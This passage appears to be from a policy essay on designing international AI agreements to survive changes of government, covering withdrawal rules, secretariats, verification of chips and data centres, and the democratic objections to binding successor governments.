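*A legislature's consent to exit.* It is unsettled whether a US president can withdraw from a treaty when Congress has forbidden it. *Congressional and Supreme Court Restraints on Treaty Termination* (2023) cites the legal scholars Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith, who think such a ban would make the president's authority to withdraw "much less certain" and courts more likely to rule on it. In December 2023 Congress barred the president from withdrawing from NATO without either the approval of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress.

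A treaty can reinforce domestic rules that require the legislature to approve withdrawal. Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union lets a member state decide to leave "in accordance with its own constitutional requirements". If an AI treaty used similar wording, the other parties could ask for evidence of the legislature's vote before accepting a notice of withdrawal. This would have little effect in countries whose constitutions don't specify who decides, or where the new government controls the legislature. It also wouldn't protect the political declarations and leader-level understandings that make up most AI commitments.

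Before signing, negotiators can contact opposition parties to try to find out what they would do in office, or even to win their support. Bell lists this as an option but warns that governments may resent a partner who doubts their promises. Such contact can also look like interference in an election. Still, the information can be valuable. In March 2015, four months before the Iran nuclear deal, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke it with the stroke of a pen. Iran agreed to the deal anyway, and the next president withdrew from it.

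A government can also involve the opposition in its negotiations. In 1985 the US Senate set up a group of members from both parties to observe the arms talks with the Soviet Union. Three years later the Senate approved the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty by 93 votes to 5, and the treaty lasted through four changes of president before Trump withdrew the United States in 2019. The observers probably helped mainly with the vote. Other things helped the treaty last, including that by 1991 the two countries had destroyed the missiles it banned.

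A standing secretariat could make it easier for a later government to return to an AI agreement, and its permanent staff could keep the agreement's technical limits up to date while governments argue. The secretariat could have authority to tighten or loosen a threshold within a fixed range without a new decision by the parties. A hostile government then couldn't weaken the agreement just by withholding consent to such revisions.

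The staff would also need money that one government cannot take away. If no member paid more than a fifth of the budget, and the secretariat held a year's spending in reserve, it could keep working for five years after its largest contributor left. The UN's AI panel had no such protection against American funding cuts.

An AI agreement can be designed so that no single state can block its entry into force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it. The United States signed it under President Clinton, but the Senate voted it down in 1999, and 30 years after its adoption the treaty is still not in force. The eleven countries that rescued the Trans-Pacific Partnership avoided this problem by dropping the rule that had given the United States a veto.

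An AI agreement cannot copy them completely. A cap on training that excluded the United States or China would leave out most of the companies it was meant to restrain, and neither country would accept the cap alone. A sensible compromise would be for the agreement to take effect in two parts. The secretariat, incident reports and common test methods could start once ten states had ratified, and the limits could follow once both the United States and China had joined. Scher and colleagues also propose phasing in their agreement, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. A government that took office early in this process would then inherit working institutions and have to decide only whether to take the next step.

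AI agreements could be designed so that verification continues during a dispute. New START lost its inspections and data exchanges while it was still in force. Such gaps would put AI agreements at greater risk, because slow detection makes cheating more attractive and AI can change a great deal in a year.

A treaty could put inspections and data exchanges in a separate protocol with a longer notice period. A government that suspended the treaty's limits would then still have to report on its chips. It could refuse, so the parties also need a way to check without its permission. Scher and colleagues rely partly on US and Chinese intelligence services, which could look for data centres by tracking chip supplies and electricity use, and would continue to do so whoever won an election. These services are much better at finding a large data centre than at working out what its chips are doing.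 To learn that, inspectors need access to the chips or to tamper-resistant devices installed on them, and such devices are still at an early stage.

Finke describes a stronger version, in which each country holds keys to the others' AI infrastructure and could halt their development by withholding those keys. A successor government could not quietly abandon such an agreement. But it seems unlikely that any government would agree to this, and Finke assumes that the parties would not have this ability.

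Each of these supports lowers the chance that a new government will end the agreement. In a repeated game, that also gives the other parties less reason to cheat beforehand. The supports would help least with an understanding between leaders that has no shared text, such as the one from Shenzhen, because there is nothing to write into law and nobody to inspect.

### The case against binding the next government

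Much of this advice would make it harder for voters to get what they voted for. If a party campaigns against an AI treaty and wins, a minimum period of membership could force it to carry out its opponents' policy for most of its term. An incumbent who expected to lose might sign a treaty for that purpose. Thomas Jefferson made a similar objection in 1789, when he wrote to James Madison that no generation had the right to bind the next. He thought every law should lapse after 19 years, though a much shorter period might be more suitable for AI agreements.

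The second part of the objection is that the treaty may be wrong. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much computing it takes to train a dangerous model, and they set their threshold low for that reason. If it is much too low, the world will go without useful medicines and cheaper services for as long as the treaty lasts. The agency that runs the treaty would also have an interest in keeping it in force. Finke worries that some people will work to keep restrictions in place even after AI has become safe to develop.

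A partial reply is that governments regularly bind their successors. They borrow money over 30 years, lease military bases and sign trade agreements, and new governments accept this because they can change course after some delay. A notice period of four or even 12 months fits this tradition, but surrendering chips under Article XV does not, because it would deprive a country of the means to act on its decision for years, and voters could not get the chips back at the next election.

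Supporters of strict limits would answer that leaving an agreement can bind later governments too. If one government abandons the limits and somebody then builds a system that people cannot control, no later government will be able to reverse the decision, whereas a halt can be lifted when voters change their minds. This is the best argument for making exit difficult, but its strength depends on the evidence that such a system is near and would be uncontrollable. People who doubt either point will see only the harm done by the halt, some of which is also irreversible, such as the deaths of patients waiting for a treatment it delayed.

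Requiring the legislature's consent to withdraw seems easier to defend than a fixed period of membership. It leaves the decision with elected politicians and only requires more of them to agree. It is also fairer if the legislature had to approve joining, because supporters and opponents of the agreement then face the same test. An election is a poor substitute for a legislative vote on withdrawal, since few people choose a government for its policy on AI treaties.

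A more practical objection is that governments will not sign agreements they cannot leave. Finke gives this some weight and adds that a government with no acceptable way out is more likely to cheat. *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* (2018) models countries that are unsure what policies they will want in future, and finds that the best agreement in the model is never so deep that it rules out exit entirely. However, the model is about economic cooperation, where a country can usually recover from a partner's departure.

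Researchers have long expected more states to join a treaty if it has an exit clause, because a state can then leave if the others do or if circumstances change. That option should matter to a government considering limits on AI, since it cannot know what the technology will look like in three years. Opinio Juris' *In Praise of Treaty Denunciations* (2005) credits Helfer with a convincing case that lawful exits can sometimes help the international legal system work.

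The statistical evidence is narrower than the theory, but it gives some support for longer notice periods. Peacock and colleagues found that states were more likely to sign environmental agreements with notice periods of over 12 months than those with exactly 12. States apparently valued protection against others leaving suddenly more than their own freedom to leave quickly. However, very few agreements had notice periods of over 12 months, and they may have been attractive for other reasons. The study compares different notice periods, so it does not show how many states would have signed without any right to leave.

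Peacock and colleagues also found that states prefer the kinds of exit clauses they have signed before, perhaps because the same legal advisers work on one treaty after another. All states would be familiar with a twelve-month notice period, but a duty to dismantle an industry before leaving would be unfamiliar and is likely to deter the countries whose membership matters most.

Negotiators could therefore begin with modest obligations and an easy exit, and tighten both later. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* notes that weak agreements often develop into more constraining ones. The usual worry is that this takes too long. In the encouraging case of the ozone treaties, governments agreed in 1985 to little more than research and cooperation, then adopted binding cuts two years later. But in two years at METR's current rate, AI time horizons would double almost seven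 times, an increase of about a hundredfold. This is why Finke would put the restrictions in place at the start and leave only the conditions for relaxing them until later.

Scheduled reviews partly answer the democratic objection, because every new government knows when it will have a say. Finke's proposal would end the agreement if the parties failed to agree at a review, so a hostile government would only have to refuse. The draft treaty would stay in force, so the same government would have to take the political risk of giving notice. An agreement that continued by default but was reviewed every two years would keep that protection and still give the parties regular chances to correct a bad threshold.

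The timing of renewals and reviews also matters. A five-year agreement that started in the autumn of 2027 would come up for renewal in the autumn of 2032, in the last weeks of an American presidential campaign, when candidates would have most to gain by attacking it. A review in the second year of each presidential term would give a new administration time to study the agreement first and would keep the decision away from the next presidential election. In Britain and Japan, elections can come at almost any time, so no date would reliably avoid them.
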